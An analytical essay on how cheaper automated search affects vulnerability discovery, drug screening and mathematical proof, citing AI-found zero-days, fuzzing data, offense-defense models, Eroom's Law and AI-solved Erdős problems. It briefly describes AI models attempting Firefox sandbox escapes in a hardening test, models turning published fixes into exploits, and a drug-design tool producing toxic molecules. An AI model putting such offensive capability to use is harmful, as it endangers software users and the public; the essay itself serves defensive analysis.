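In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain that the slow-adoption argument was about jobs and the economy. They don't rely on it to keep attackers away, because an attacker can do harm without first reorganizing a company. Misuse, they write, depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. *Mythos, Measured* (2026), a brief from the IT services company Hexaware, reports that in May 2026 Google disclosed the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. The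 exploit got around two-factor authentication, the extra code or prompt that many services require at login.

Slow adoption may even make things worse. A criminal group can try a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and a trained employee before it can scan its own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They are more optimistic about biology, where an attacker still needs materials, equipment and know-how that governments can make harder to get.

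### Evidence that would count against the view

If attacks using newly found flaws multiplied while working exploits stayed as expensive as before, that would mean finding had been the hard part. If exploits also became cheap, the view could be right about the past but give little reassurance about the future. Distinguishing these cases requires separate figures for each step, which few companies publish. Pesoli and colleagues ask for the cost per finding with proven impact, the share of submitted reports that hold up, and the time it takes to validate and patch a flaw.

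Some warning signs would be public. Attackers might start using much more than 1% of published vulnerabilities, or turn from stolen passwords to new flaws. Google counted 90 zero-days in use during 2025. A steep rise from that number, especially in attacks on obscure programs, would suggest that a shortage of flaws had been protecting people. The absence of these signs would be weaker evidence, because the most skilled attackers often go undetected.

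In biology, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would be seriously weakened if people with little laboratory experience, working with an AI system and no expert present, could reliably complete long procedures that had previously taken specialists years to learn. High scores on written questions would be only weak evidence against it.

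## The view that cheap search favours those who remove hazards

Finding software flaws became much easier once before, with fuzzing. In the early 1990s, Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them, as *Raise or Check?* (2026) recounts. The method needed little expertise, and attackers adopted it widely around the turn of the century, according to *Fuzzing: The State of the Art* (2012), an Australian defence report. Free tools such as AFL and libFuzzer then made fuzzing easier still. GitHub Security Lab's *How to escape from the fuzz* describes how someone can run a ready-made fuzzer on a program that nobody has fuzzed before and get inputs that trigger flaws. Some people feared that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues write that it did.

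But fuzzing helped defenders too, because they could run it all the time. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to test important open-source programs for free. It fuzzes each project in short, frequent cycles, often daily. When a program crashes, the maintainers get a report that narrows down which code change introduced the flaw. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026) explains that these reports stay private for 90 days or until the project fixes the flaw, so the maintainers have a head start over anyone who reads them later.

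Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page credits the service with helping to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects by May 2025. The service covered 1,320 projects by that August. Most reports lead to a repair. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) collected 72,660 reports and found that 56,173 (77%) were marked as fixed. The rest included open reports and crashes that nobody could reproduce.

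These figures show that maintainers will fix large numbers of flaws when somebody else pays for the search, but not whether maintainers or attackers gained more from fuzzing, since nobody knows how many flaws attackers found the same way and kept to themselves. Fuzzing also missed many flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview on about a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, and it took complete control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets. Two earlier Anthropic models had not done this on any of the targets.

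### Two forecasts from interested parties

Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course as fuzzers. They think attackers may gain in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly, but in the long term they expect defenders to direct their resources more efficiently and fix flaws before new code ships. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first so that defenders could start early, and *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the goal as a "durable advantage" for them. Anthropic also sells the tool, and it will have many more customers if defenders everywhere need to search their code with the best models. It offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes.

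Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is more confident in *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026. Fuzzers missed flaws that an expert could spot by reading the code. An attacker needs only one flaw and could spend months of expert labour looking for it, but Mozilla could not pay experts to read everything that closely. If a model can find whatever an expert can, the attacker loses this advantage, because the defender can find the same flaws at low cost. Mozilla's team had seen no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview could not. Nor had the model found anything beyond the reach of an elite human researcher, which Mozilla takes as a sign that better models won't keep uncovering entirely new kinds. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can at last find them all.

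Mozilla has an interest in telling users that its browser is becoming safe, and it got early access to the model through a collaboration with Anthropic. It also has first-hand experience of fixing the flaws the model found. In May it acknowledged that it had not yet found all the latent flaws. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that in November the team was still using AI models to find and fix more.

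### Ten flaws and two searchers

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe had worked out years earlier why more searching might help attackers first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, consider an attacker who wants zero-days in a system and a defender who wants to fix them. The defender stands for everyone with an interest in fixing the system. Suppose the system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is

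A × (N − D) / N.

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender missed. In this simple version, the two sides search independently, each finds flaws in proportion to its effort until none are left, and nobody adds new flaws. Better tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides.

The table applies the formula to a system with ten flaws, where both sides find the same number of them. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

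| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99.2% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws that the defender has missed. After each side has found five, the defender misses so few that this number falls, even though the attacker keeps finding more flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the attacker walks around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much.

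The last column is less comforting, because when each side finds nine flaws, the attacker is left with none only if both missed the same one, which happens one time in ten. The defender's progress therefore does little to stop an attacker who needs just one zero-day until the defender has found every flaw. The defender does better by searching harder than the attacker. If the defender finds nine flaws and the attacker finds three, the attacker has a 30% chance of holding the one that remains.

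Diminishing returns make the last few flaws expensive to find. If each new flaw takes twice as many machines as the last, a 13-fold fall in price lets each side find eight or nine flaws instead of five. The attacker's expected number of zero-days drops from 2.5 to 1.6 or 0.9, but the chance of having at least one is still 90% or more. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that diminishing returns don't change the basic pattern, though they can delay the stage that favours defenders.

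A system with a very large number of flaws may be far from that stage. If it has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect 9.9 zero-days, only 0.1 fewer than if the defender had found none. If both sides double their finds, the attacker can expect nearly twice as many zero-days. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued along these lines in 2005 that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws, because they seldom find the ones attackers have. In the model, his conclusion holds when both sides search little but fails when they search a lot.

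Garfinkel and Dafoe also thought that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human searching does, which would help the defender. In the extreme case, both sides find the same five flaws out of ten, and the attacker has no zero-days. AISLE reported that different tools' findings barely overlap, which suggests this benefit may be small.

More spending on both sides doesn't favour defenders in every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a warship. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and nine in ten hit, an average of one missile gets through from a salvo of ten, and ten from a salvo of 100. An interceptor stops only one missile and leaves the route open to the next, whereas fixing a flaw prevents every attacker from using it.

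### Removing flaws without finding them

Formal verification could spare defenders the search for the last flaw. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must never do. Suppose a program stores a list of 100 numbers and the specification forbids it to read any position outside that list. A tester would try many inputs and watch for a forbidden read, whereas a verifier proves, for every place where the code reads from the list, that no input can push the position out of range. A proof assistant, software such as Lean that mechanically checks every step of a proof, can then confirm that the argument has no gaps. If it has none, the program contains no flaws of this kind, and an attacker who searches for one will find nothing, however little the search costs.

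Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that defenders will lose if security remains a contest to find flaws, because they have to find every flaw and an attacker needs only one. They also have to keep making repairs for as long as better tools find flaws that earlier ones missed. A proof covers flaws that nobody has found yet. Galois, which sells verification work, concedes that the method has been around for decades and that most developers haven't used it because writing the proofs takes experts an immense amount of time. It expects AI to change this now that models have become good at mathematical proof.

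However, a proof rules out only the misbehaviour that its specification covers. The program in the example could still read the wrong one of its 100 numbers. A hospital's records system could fully meet a specification about memory and still show one patient's file to another patient. Somebody has to state in advance exactly what counts as misbehaviour, which is hardest for logic flaws, like the login page that admits the wrong person. A proof about the code may also rest on assumptions about the hardware and other software around it.

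Some programming languages offer a milder guarantee. They automatically prevent forbidden memory operations, except in passages that the programmer exempts because they have to handle memory directly. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in one such passage of a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not build a working exploit.

Defenders can also make a whole class of flaws less useful to attackers without proving that their software has none. Niels Provos wrote the OpenBSD code that contained the 27-year-old flaw. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) says he reproduced the find with several models, one of them an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. He therefore assumes that attackers have tools as good as the defenders', and thinks defenders can't win by patching faster. He prefers to limit what an attacker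 can do after finding a flaw. For example, if a company's servers can't contact outside addresses without permission, an intruder on one of them can't easily fetch more software. In his own analysis, three controls of this kind would have hindered about 65% of the published breaches he studied.

One defence in Firefox provides a small test of this view. Security researchers had several times escaped the browser's sandbox, the enclosure that limits the damage a hostile web page can do, by using variations on one trick. Mozilla changed the design to block the trick in general instead of repairing each case. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the AI models later tried this line of escape many times and the new design stopped them. The models searched far more persistently than the people the design was built to stop.

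### What has to be true

Defenders can win by searching only if the stock of flaws is finite and they find flaws faster than programmers add them. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, in which case flaws might become more complex faster than tools get better at finding them. *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Firefox 159 still brought 167 security patches in October 2026. That number can't show whether the stock is running out, because it depends on how hard Mozilla searched as well as how many flaws were left.

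Defenders also have to search before attackers do. They are well placed to do so because they can scan each change before releasing it, which Mozilla plans to do routinely. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result assumes that companies will invest in defence. Under the formula, if the defender finds no flaws, the attacker is left with every flaw they find. This is the case for much of the neglected software that worries Ptacek and Sistany.

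In the model, a flaw is also harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice somebody has to remove it. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Since July 2026, Google's OSS-Fuzz has tried to reduce this work by sending some projects a tested, AI-written fix along with the report (Kilian and Ingram, *From Finding to Fixing*, 2026). Google engineers review each fix during the trial period. Publishing a fix can also reveal the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how an open-weight model attacked Firefox by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can write fixes and get them to users quickly. Outside software, it may be impossible to remove the hazard.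 A chemist who discovers that a molecule is poisonous can warn people or develop an antidote, but can't make the molecule harmless.

The three views of cheap search differ on how well searchers can check hits, how many hazards remain, how far a find is from actual harm, and whether anyone will remove the hazards in time. These are factual questions whose answers may vary by field. Those who think expensive search kept people safe doubt that anyone will remove the hazards in time, especially in neglected systems, while Mozilla and Anthropic expect that defenders eventually can. People also disagree about whether it works to withhold a powerful search tool or its results. Withholding can give defenders time to act, but only until attackers get a similar tool or make the same finds themselves.

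## Drug screening: more candidates did not mean more drugs

Drug companies automated their searches decades before anyone used AI models to search source code, so they have the longest record of what happens when candidates become cheap to generate. Between 1950 and 2010, several of the industry's main tools became hundreds or thousands of times more productive. Over the same period, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about a hundredfold.

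### How a screen works

High-throughput screening tests a large collection of molecules, called a library, against one biological target, usually a protein involved in a disease. A library typically holds about 100,000 compounds, according to Technology Networks' *Navigating Drug Discovery With High-Throughput Screening*. Biologists devise an assay, a miniature test that gives a signal, such as a glow, when a compound affects the target. Robots put each compound into its own tiny well with some of the target, and a detector reads the signals. A computer then lists the compounds whose signal passes a set threshold. Screeners call these compounds hits, which at this stage means only that they passed the first test.

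The expensive work comes afterwards. Scientists repeat the test to weed out flukes, and chemists make variants of the surviving compounds to strengthen the useful effect and reduce unwanted ones. Scientists then test the best variants in cells, then animals, then people. Phase 1 trials test safety in a small group, Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 trials test whether the benefit holds in a larger group.

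The early steps of drug discovery became much cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold through the 1980s and 1990s, and that screening cut the cost of testing a library of molecules against a protein tenfold from the mid-1990s. Contract laboratories now run screens for companies that can't afford their own robots, so more people can search.

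Some of these searches led to drugs. The HIV drug maraviroc began as a hit in a Pfizer screen. In *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research*, Macarron, Banks and colleagues (2011) defend the method as part of a proven tool kit. They consider its wider use essential for finding new chemotypes, which are molecules with a different core structure from known ones.

### Fewer drugs per dollar

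Macarron and colleagues were answering critics who blamed screening for a long decline in the industry's productivity. A year later, the analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues published the best-known measurement of that decline in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012). They found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved roughly every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. Over sixty years, that is about a hundredfold fall. They named the pattern Eroom's Law, reversing the spelling of "Moore" in Moore's Law, the rule of thumb about the rapid improvement of computer chips.

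Scannell, in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, notes that US drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010. But spending rose, and most of the cost of a new drug comes from the candidates that failed.

Scannell and his colleagues gave four main explanations in 2012. One, the "better than the Beatles" problem, is that a new drug has to compete with excellent old ones, which still work just as well and become cheap when their patents expire. Generics, the cheap copies of these old drugs, made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%. In Weitzman's terms, Pandora already holds a large prize, so fewer of the closed boxes are worth their fee. Regulators have also grown more cautious, adding requirements after each drug disaster and seldom dropping old ones. Companies also tended to add money and staff to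 research in the hope of beating their rivals.

The remaining explanation is that the industry overrated brute force. Drug candidates are more likely to fail in trials today than they were in the 1970s. Many people had assumed the opposite would happen, and that a larger share of candidates would prove safe and effective in patients as biologists identified more targets and machines tested more molecules against them.

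Screening can't have caused most of the decline, which began decades before robots were used, and productivity might have fallen further without it. Scientists defending the method told the trade journalist McGee that investments in it take many years to mature, though one of them, David Burns of Abbott Laboratories, agreed that it is "not the panacea". Still, a huge fall in the price of a candidate was not enough to make drugs cheaper to find.

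### What a better test is worth

Scannell and Bosley used predictive validity to explain why brute-force screening might disappoint. Predictive validity is the correlation between a test's results and the outcome that matters. A test with a validity of 1 ranks molecules exactly as full trials in patients would, while a test with a validity of 0 ranks them no better than chance.

Suppose a company tests N molecules and develops the one with the highest score. Scores and true quality both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and we measure both in standard deviations above the average. The highest of N scores then has an expected value m(N), which is about 3.2 for 1,000 molecules and 4.4 for 100,000. The expected true quality of the winning molecule is

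ρ × m(N),

where ρ is the predictive validity. The winner's true quality is lower than its score because it won partly by luck or through some quirk of the test. The table shows the results for several tests.

| Predictive validity | Best of 1,000 | Best of 10,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.37 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
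| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

With a validity of 0.5, testing 100,000 molecules instead of 1,000 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.6 to 2.2. If the validity falls to about 0.37 as testing expands, the expected quality stays at 1.6 and the company gains nothing from the extra tests. Raising the validity from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the winner's expected quality as much as testing ten times as many molecules. When the validity is 0.2, even testing 100 times as many makes little difference.

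Suppose, in the same model, that one molecule in 100 is good enough to become a drug. With a validity of 0.5, the top-scoring molecule out of 1,000 has about a 21% chance of being good enough, and the top-scoring molecule out of 100,000 has about a 44% chance. If the validity drops to 0.37, the chance for the top scorer out of 100,000 falls to about 23%.

Scannell and Bosley's own model is more general. It selects every molecule that scores above a pass mark and counts how many of those would succeed. Over much of the range they examined, changing the validity by 0.1 mattered more than changing the throughput tenfold. They suspect that most people in drug research would be impressed by a tenfold gain in speed but would dismiss a 0.1 difference in validity as noise, if they could measure it at all. The results were often, but not always, similar when they replaced the normal distribution with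 others.

They also modelled several tests in a row, each passing only the top tenth of molecules. If four tests all have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome and with each other, a company screens 22 molecules for each real success, and only 9% of the molecules that pass all four are false positives. With correlations of 0.3, it screens about 739 for each success, and 52% of those that pass are false positives. An extra test can even make decisions worse if it mostly repeats an earlier one and predicts little about how patients will respond, because two tests that agree may share the same error.

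### Why validity may have fallen

The arithmetic shows that a modest loss of validity could cancel a large gain in throughput. Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that this happened, but the arithmetic doesn't prove it. They argue that good tests become redundant once they have led to effective drugs. For example, animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so companies have little reason to use the models again. Research has moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where the models are poor. Researchers keep using these models because nothing better exists and no cure has made them unnecessary.

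Some older methods were also more valid. In the 1950s and 1960s, doctors tried many compounds directly on patients, with a freedom that Scannell says "would cause horror today". They tested few compounds by today's standards and often ran their experiments badly, but they could see whether a compound helped patients.

The hypothesis is hard to confirm. To measure a test's validity precisely, researchers would have to give a large number of candidates to people, including the ones that failed the test, which nobody can do. Managers can easily count the molecules a laboratory tested last month but can only make an educated guess at the test's validity, and Scannell and Bosley think this leads companies to manage the wrong thing. The market also rewards new molecules more than better disease models. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it develops a better model and uses it to prove a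 new mechanism, competitors can use that mechanism for free. As of 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on laboratory and animal models that, Scannell writes, nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

### Has the trend turned?

The decline stopped around 2010, and productivity has since risen modestly. According to Charles River Laboratories, a contract research company, the US approved 20 novel drugs in 2005 and 46 in 2025. Scannell attributes much of the improvement to genetics. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can build a laboratory model that closely matches the patients, so its validity is high. This fits the argument that quality matters more than quantity, although he offered the explanation after the rise. Many of these diseases are rare, so each new drug can treat fewer patients.

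The number of drug candidates has grown faster than the number of approvals. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, before falling to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the data company Citeline changed how it collects its figures. The number in development therefore grew about fourfold, while approvals a little more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the count includes approved drugs being tested for new uses, and because many of today's candidates could still succeed.

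Costs have kept rising. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, which follows the largest drug companies, puts the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, and says inflation is not the main reason. The expected yearly return on research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Most of that recovery came from the very profitable GLP-1 drugs, a group of treatments for obesity and diabetes, without which the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* reports that recent gains in clinical programme productivity did not last, as trials took longer overall and the gaps between them grew by three months.

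### What AI has changed so far

AI has made candidates even easier to find, because a computer can score a molecule that nobody has made. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a model on the measured effects of 2,335 molecules on bacteria, then used it to search a database of more than 107 million. They tested 23 of its suggestions in the laboratory, and eight worked against bacteria. Members of the same group have since used AI to design antibiotics from scratch, including two that worked against drug-resistant infections in mice. Antibiotics suit this kind of search unusually well, because a laboratory test can show within a day or so whether a compound stops bacteria growing, and animal models of infection are among the most valid in medicine.

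Most diseases have no such test, and the trial results of AI-found drugs show the effect. *Redefining drug discovery* cites an analysis in which 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules (88%) had succeeded in Phase 1 by the end of 2023, compared with a historical industry rate of 40% to 65%. In Phase 2 only about 40% succeeded, no better than usual. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the gap to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body absorbs and clears it, and AI seems good at designing for those. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on whether the researchers were right about the disease.

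If both rates hold, about 35% of AI-found drugs would get through the first two phases, compared with 16% to 26% of ordinary ones. That would be a saving, but the Boston Consulting Group, whose analysis ProMarket describes, calls the net effect positive but modest, assuming Phase 3 success rates don't change.

The Phase 1 advantage may not be entirely due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites critics who point out that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the data themselves. A newer comparison, described by Roland (2026) in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, addresses some of these objections.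 The institute compared a vetted set of AI programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. The AI programmes succeeded 75% of the time in Phase 1, substantially more often than the others, and about as often as the others in Phase 2. The set was small, and success rates across the industry did not change.

In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with decodingbio, Scannell warned that AI trained on data from poor biological models just produces more wrong answers per second. But AI could also improve the tests, for instance by predicting more accurately how a disease will respond in people. We can't learn much about this from trial results so far, because drugs take years to reach Phase 2, and those with results came from much weaker AI models than the ones in use today.

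Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test than most because AI chose both its target and its structure. PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial* reports that in a Phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20.3. The groups were small, averaging about 18 people, because the patients were split between three dosing schedules and a placebo. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), dosed the first patient in September in a Phase 3 trial that will follow about 320 patients for a year. A success would show that AI can pick a target that matters to patients, though one drug can't show how often it does so.

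### Weak checks and searches for harm

When hits are expensive to check, the drug industry's experience suggests paying for a better test before paying for more candidates. A bigger search with a weak test mostly finds candidates that are better at passing the test. This also applies to searches meant to protect people. A regulator that screens thousands of chemicals for toxicity with a poor test will get a long list of suspects and little idea of which ones to ban.

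The experience of drug screening applies less well to fields with good checks. The automatic check for a memory flaw in software has a validity close to 1, and in Scannell and Bosley's model extra throughput helps most when validity is that high.

Someone looking for a way to do harm also faces fewer requirements than a drug company. A drug has to act on the disease, reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough, spare everything else and improve on existing treatments. If one molecule in ten met each of these five requirements, independently of the others, only one in 100,000 would meet all five, but one in ten would meet any given one. Molecules that damage the body are much easier to find than molecules that heal it, and researchers who asked a drug-design program for toxic molecules in 2022 quickly got thousands of suggestions. An attacker also has no regulator to satisfy and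 no need to outdo existing poisons, so two of the four explanations for Eroom's Law don't apply to attackers.

Attackers still can't run clinical trials to check their predictions, and a molecule predicted to be toxic may be harmless, unstable or impossible to make. A usable weapon must also meet requirements beyond toxicity, which could make it nearly as hard to find as a drug. But where causing harm takes fewer steps than healing, automated search will help people find biological and chemical hazards sooner than treatments, because each treatment must first go through years of trials.

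## Automated proof: search where every answer can be checked

A proof assistant such as Lean tests whether a proof is correct with a predictive validity of almost exactly 1. Drug companies have no check this reliable. Because Lean rejects the false proofs that a weaker check would let through, mathematicians can search with a generator whose proofs are nearly always wrong.

As with software, a proof covers only the statement somebody wrote down, which may not be the one they meant. People therefore still have to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

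### Searches before language models

In 1933, the mathematician Edward Huntington published three equations from which all the rules of Boolean algebra follow. This is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Herbert Robbins then asked whether a simpler equation could replace one of the three:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Here + works like "or" and n works like "not". The question stayed open for more than 60 years. McCune (1996) announced in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that EQP, a theorem-proving program developed at Argonne National Laboratory, had proved that the answer is yes.

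EQP began with Robbins's equation and two equations from Huntington. Whenever one side of an equation matched part of another, the program replaced that part with the other side to get a new equation. It simplified the results, discarded repeats and anything too long, and continued until it reached an equation already known to be enough to complete the proof. The search took about eight days on one processor. Earlier programs that tackled famous theorems were often built for a single problem, but EQP was general-purpose, and its proof was short enough for a person to check by hand.

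The next result had a proof that nobody could read. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. This is impossible even for just the numbers up to 7,825. But there are more than 10^2355 ways to divide those numbers, far too many for any computer to try one by one.

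Heule and his colleagues gave each number a variable that is true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. Each triple adds two conditions, that its three variables can't all be true and that they can't all be false. A program called a SAT solver can rule out huge numbers of divisions at once. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, for example, 5 must be in the second, which may force the placement of other numbers until two conditions conflict. The solver can then discard every division with 3 and 4 in the first group. One program split the problem into about a million parts, choosing splits that would force the placement of as many other numbers as possible, and a second program worked through the parts.

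The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes, which a separate program checked. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full proof. The proof establishes beyond reasonable doubt that the answer is no, but gives a human reader little idea why.

The mathematician Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in 2024 to determine which of 4,694 simple laws imply which others. Each is a law that an operation on two things might obey, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for any operation. Checking whether the first law implies the second for every ordered pair means answering 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. At an hour each, they would take one person about 11,000 working years, and hardly any of the answers would be useful enough to justify an hour's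 work.

A program can try to show that one law implies another by looking for a chain of substitutions from the first to the second, much as EQP did. Showing that it doesn't requires an operation that obeys the first law and breaks the second. Averaging two numbers, for instance, is commutative but not associative, because the result depends on which pair comes first. Computers searched small tables of possible operations for such counterexamples. As *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains, a single table with six elements can settle several questions.

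Many other answers followed from ones already proved, because if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Processing all 22 million answers as separate theorems would have taken Lean too long, so the project proved a smaller set from which the rest follow. People had to invent new constructions for some of the hardest cases. Lean's exact checking also made it easier for strangers to collaborate, since nobody had to trust a contributor whose proof Lean had accepted.

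### Problems nobody had spent time on

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and posed problems in many different sources. Thomas Bloom gathered them on a website, which by the end of October 2025 listed 1,105 problems and marked 685 of them open. That label could mean that experts had tried and failed, that nobody had tried, or that somebody had published a solution and the site's contributors hadn't noticed.

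AI models were first useful for finding old solutions, which saved effort without proving anything new. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke describe using the model to find published solutions to ten problems on the list and notable partial progress on ten others. They write that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that somebody had already solved.

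New proofs followed in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents the first problem on the list that AI is recognized as having solved autonomously, with no earlier solution known. A forum participant who had often found old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved looked for one and found nothing. That is good evidence that the proof was new, though a literature search can't rule out a forgotten paper. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), however, an AI proof of Problem 397 turned out to answer a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

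Google DeepMind then ran its research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems marked open at the time. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so human experts had to evaluate the promising ones. They counted 13 problems as resolved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five of the solutions seemed to be new and the other eight were already in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives the split as four and nine. The number of new solutions could still fall if somebody finds one of them in an older paper.

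Even by the higher count, only one problem in 140 yielded a new proof. A mathematician who spent a week on each problem would need more than 13 years to get five results, most of them minor. If an AI attempt cost $10, trying all 700 problems would cost $7,000, or $1,400 per new proof, before paying the experts who checked the answers. At that price, the search can be worth continuing even with a hit rate below 1%.

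Tao keeps a public wiki of AI work on the Erdős problems. The table gives rounded counts of the wiki's entries, taken from a summary in *From Solvers to Research*. The entries vary widely and some problems appear more than once, so the sum of the counts is not the number of solved problems.

| Kind of entry | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| AI did nearly all the work, and nobody has found comparable earlier work | 60 |
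| AI did nearly all the work, and somebody later found comparable earlier work | 25 |
| AI did nearly all the work, building on known earlier work | 40 |
| People and AI both contributed significantly | 115–130 |
| AI searched for earlier work | 80 |

About half of the entries in which AI did nearly all the work have no known counterpart in the literature. Tao cautions on the wiki that the problems vary enormously in difficulty. A few are famous and extremely hard, but many are lesser-known problems that experts have barely explored, and he considers these well suited to AI tools. People may have spent only a few hours on a problem that stood open for 50 years. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* similarly describes problem 728 as a minor question that was solved with known methods.

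Broader counts also mix old and new results. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collected 717 records of named open problems from papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remain open and 93 are partly resolved. The oldest problem it lists as fully resolved is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, posed in 1913, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The count also can't give a success rate, since people rarely write papers about failed attempts.

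### Beyond neglected questions

Neglect can't explain the result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that, under a smooth outside force, such a flow can stop being smooth, with some quantity in it becoming infinite in a finite time.

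*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running an internal OpenAI model found the proof in 88 hours. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. That is about a century of continuous work for a single agent. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. An outside estimate puts the cost to a customer at several million to ten million dollars, and OpenAI's computing cost at perhaps one million. The search was cheap only compared with the cost of the decades of work that experts had already done.

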